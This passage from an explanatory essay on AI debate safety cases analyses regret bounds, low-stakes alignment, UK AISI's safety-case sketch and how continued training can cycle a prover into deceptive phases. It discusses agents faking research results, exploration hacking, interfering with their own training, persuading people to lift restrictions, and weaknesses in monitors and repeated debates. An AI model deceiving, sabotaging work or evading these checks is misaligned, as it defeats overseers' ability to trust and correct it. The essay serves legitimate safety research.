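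Counting admissions would not detect a model that quietly did worse work on some kinds of task. A developer could look for this by giving each checkpoint the same tasks under two different descriptions and comparing the results. If the gap in performance grew during training, an earlier checkpoint would be safer in that respect.

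## Does training that continues during deployment make an average guarantee enough?

A developer who keeps training a model while people use it doesn't have to choose one checkpoint. Each answer comes from the current checkpoint, so over a long deployment users receive answers from checkpoints throughout the run. If every checkpoint gives the same number of answers, an average guarantee limits the share of wrong answers even if the run cycles forever.

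Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for debaters who must learn how the judge decides. In each round, a Proposer answers a question and defends the answer, a Responder argues against it, and both see the verdict. A round is irrefutable if the Proposer gives the right answer with arguments that no reply could defeat, so mistakes can happen only in the other rounds. The Proposer's regret is its number of losses, since a Proposer who knew the judge would never lose. The Responder's regret is its number of losses outside irrefutable rounds. Exactly one player loses each round, so each round that isn't irrefutable adds one to the loser's regret, and the total number of mistakes cannot exceed the sum of the two regrets. If the regrets are 30 and 20 after 10,000 rounds, the debaters have made at most 50 mistakes, though all 50 could have come in a row.

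The result helps only if the players can keep regret low. In one example from the same paper, the winning argument changes unpredictably from question to question. Players who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time there, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

### Low-stakes alignment

The total number of errors is the right measure if no short run of errors can do much harm. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, the system may behave badly for a while when it gets a new kind of question, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

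Formally, the goal is a total utility within order Lk√T of what an aligned model would achieve. T is the total number of decisions, and L is the largest loss that any single decision can cause if an aligned model makes all later decisions. The delay k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it.

Christiano's argument replaces aligned decisions with the AI's real ones, one at a time, starting at step 1. Each replacement adds the difference between the aligned decision and the real one at that step to the total shortfall. If the training objective measures each difference correctly, the total shortfall is also the learner's regret compared with the aligned model. For convex losses and a fixed aligned model, gradient descent keeps this regret within order Lk√T.

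The average loss per decision therefore shrinks, but slowly if the delay is long. If k = 200 and the bound's unstated constant is 1, the bound falls below the worst possible total, LT, only after 40,000 decisions. The bound on the average loss falls to 0.01L after 400 million decisions.

The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound anyway, because whatever gradient descent fails to find should limit both the aligned and unaligned models. The aligned model used for comparison also improves during deployment, whereas ordinary regret uses a fixed benchmark. Christiano thinks similar methods can handle this, or that a comparison with the best aligned model at the end of training would be good enough.

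An oversight game adds another difficulty because its rewards are not the developer's utility. In the check-or-trust game, the prover has zero regret over the four-checkpoint loop but still deceives on 20% of its answers. If each deception causes harm L, the total harm is 0.2LT, which grows linearly with T. Low regret in the game limits this harm only if equilibrium play is honest.

### The debate safety case

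UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch applies this reasoning to debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, which here is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research. The main threat is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then both the agent and the datacentre are reset. Any of the agent's actions can be debated, and the developer retrains the model every k steps with the same rewards as before deployment.

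The argument has four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to supply the proof for the second claim. Continued training supports the third, and a footnote gives the resulting limit on total loss, which is of order

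Lk√T + Lε′T.

The first term is the loss from adapting to new questions. The second is the loss from errors that remain at equilibrium, assuming each is as harmful as possible. With k = 200, ε′ = 1% and constants of 1, the two terms are equal after 400 million decisions, and the second is larger after that.

For the fourth claim, UK AISI counts bad actions. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could together sabotage the research. The developer would calculate the expected number of bad actions from the error rate, the number of actions in a run and the delay before retraining, then argue that the agent is very unlikely to reach Z.

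Christiano's condition requires Lk to be small, so the developer can tolerate a whole period between updates in which every decision is bad. UK AISI's argument allows for settings where such a period would be disastrous, as long as few decisions in any one period are bad. Those settings require a low error rate in every period, but a bound on total loss limits only the average.

### Why cycling is a separate failure

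The claim that training has reached equilibrium rests partly on evidence that it has stopped changing. UK AISI suggests checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. It names exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids well-rewarded strategies, as the main way training could settle somewhere other than the intended equilibrium, but calls this judgement mostly a hunch. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk on the same research programme, goes further and says that showing convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking.

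Cycling can happen without exploration hacking. In the check-or-trust loop, the prover lies at checkpoint 3 because it has explored lying and found it profitable. More thorough exploration would lead it to lie sooner and speed up the cycle.

Diminishing returns do not rule out a cycle either, since average reward over the loop stays at 0.2 however long training lasts. Lechner and colleagues describe another case in which flat rewards are misleading. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the Proposer changes its answer or argument only after losing. It has a strong argument, which proves the right answer whatever the Responder does, and a weak one, for which the verdict depends on the Responder's reply. With probability one quarter, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder always concedes, that Proposer wins every round with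 the wrong answer. Its rewards look stable even though the Responder's regret grows in every round.

A critic commenting on UK AISI's online post about the sketch has the opposite worry, that debaters will always improve with further training. Returns would then never flatten, and a developer would need another way to decide when the debaters are good enough.

If training is cycling when deployment begins, further updates continue the cycle. UK AISI relies on the model facing the same pressure towards truthfulness in deployment as in training. In the check-or-trust game, the same pressure makes the prover honest when checking is frequent and deceptive when checking is rare. A developer who deployed the honest prover from checkpoint 1 and kept training both players would soon have the deceptive prover from checkpoint 3. Freezing the prover would prevent this but would also stop it from adapting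 to new questions.

A long honest deployment can create the conditions for a deceptive phase. In the free-checking game with slow forgetting, the average deception rate is about 1%, but all the deception comes in five consecutive rounds after about 470 honest ones.

### Twenty errors in one window

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in each window between updates, and twenty errors in the same window are enough to cause serious harm. If the average error rate over the whole deployment is 1%, the agent makes an average of two errors per window.

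If each action is wrong independently with probability 1%, the number of errors in a window follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 20 or more is about 3 in 10¹⁴. At two windows a day, the developer would expect to wait tens of billions of years for a harmful window.

The same average allows very different patterns:

| Pattern of errors | Share of windows with at least 20 errors |
|---|---|
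| Independent errors, 1% in every window | 3 in 10¹⁴ |
| All 200 actions wrong in one window in 100 | 1% |
| Exactly 20 actions wrong in one window in ten | 10% |

Every row has the same expected number of errors per window, two, so a safety case needs the whole distribution. UK AISI suggests using probability distributions over the error rate, which could include bad phases. But a developer would have to estimate how often those phases occur and how bad they are, and an average guarantee doesn't provide either estimate.

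Forgetting produces roughly this pattern of one bad window in 100. If each round of the free-checking game is a window, the five deceptive rounds contain 1,000 bad actions, and all five are harmful. Less extreme phases can also be dangerous. The chance of at least 20 errors in a window is about 0.27% at a 5% error rate and about 53% at a 10% error rate.

If the average error rate is ε, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction 200ε/20 = 10ε of windows are harmful. For the average alone to guarantee that at most one window in a million is harmful, the error rate must be at most one in ten million.

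The developer could also update more often. If a deceptive phase always lasted five updates, updating after every three actions would limit the phase to 15 bad actions, which is below the threshold. However, each update would then use less data, so the verifier might need more updates to recover.

### Safeguards against a bad phase

UK AISI's safeguards were designed mainly to protect against an agent that saves its errors for cases where the judge can't catch them. They would also help against cycling, some more than others.

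- **Isolation.** Resetting the agent and the datacentre stops bad actions from building up across runs. It does not limit the errors within one run. UK AISI warns that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system. In a cycle, they wouldn't even need to coordinate, because every run that uses a deceptive checkpoint would tend to lie.
- **Monitoring.** The sketch has developers log and monitor conversations with a second copy of the model, which gives advice but cannot run code. Similar checks on the agent could reveal a bad phase. If trusted reviewers could reliably judge ten random actions out of 200, they would find an error immediately in a window where every action was bad. At a 10% error rate, they would find at least one error about 65% of the time. Debate verdicts are a poor substitute for trusted reviewers, because an opponent that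 has become lax will let lies through.
- **Repeated debates.** Before anyone uses a paper, a "checker" version of the model debates it n times, and the paper must pass every time. If each debate independently has a 50% chance of exposing a false paper, it passes ten debates with a probability of about 0.1%. But if the checker is in a lax phase and each debate has only a 5% chance, the false paper passes about 60% of the time.

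UK AISI would train the checker until it converges, but a developer would again need evidence that it has stopped cycling. The developer could instead draw a different saved checkpoint of the checker for each debate. If 1% of checkpoints were lax, a false paper would pass ten debates about 0.1% of the time, wherever the current checkpoint was in its cycle.

A different protocol could remove the incentive that drives the cycle. In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, one debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, can either object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to debate further. Honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. If Alice chooses which answer to defend, an honest Alice always wins, so she gains nothing by lying even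 when Bob is lax. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable for this kind of equilibrium than for the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate.

Dominance still allows ties, because Alice also wins by lying if Bob never looks for the lie. Bob picks subclaims at random, with probabilities that come from solving an optimisation problem about Alice's split. A developer could probably run this step as ordinary code, so Bob would not need to learn how to check and could not lose that skill as training continues.

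The drawback is that catching a lie can take many debates. If ρ, which measures how sensitive an argument is to errors, is 4 and the debate is three levels deep, Bob may have only a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie in one debate. Catching it with 99% probability would then take about 290 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

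### Doubts about the low-stakes assumption

UK AISI states that its argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm. In those settings, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining after a disastrous action comes too late. One idea for extending the argument is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. This could reduce the harm from independent errors, but the candidates from a deceptive checkpoint might all be bad.

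Some critics doubt that the proposed deployment would be low-stakes. One commenter on UK AISI's post expects the debaters, the simulated judge, or all of them together to persuade people to release the system from its restrictions, and sees little time between AI that is competent enough to help and AI that is far beyond human control. One of the sketch's authors replied that the low-stakes claim was the sketch's weakest part, that the agent might also interfere with its own online training, and that the claim was a stopgap while the team worked on the rest. But the author was more optimistic that there would be a period when other controls could handle these threats and debate could catch subtler sabotage.

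Harm can also build up slowly. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand. Pfau gives the example of a research assistant whose answers all look reasonable but steer people away from one line of research. Neither a low error rate nor a limit on errors per window would rule this out, because each answer could be correct.

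Continued training also depends on the judge remaining reliable. Another commenter worried that debates would push human or simulated judges into unfamiliar questions, where they might be confused or manipulated. One reply proposed keeping the questions similar to those in training and retraining the simulated judges as well. Even rare wrong verdicts could weaken the guarantee. For cooperative debaters, Lechner and colleagues prove an upper bound of 16wd expected mistakes, where w is the number of wrong verdicts and d is the mistake limit when every verdict is correct. If d is 5 and one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, the bound allows errors on up to 8% of answers for as long as deployment lasts.

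Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed case in four models. This is reassuring about those models on those tasks, but a model that keeps training would need to be retested often enough to catch a bad phase that lasts only a few updates.
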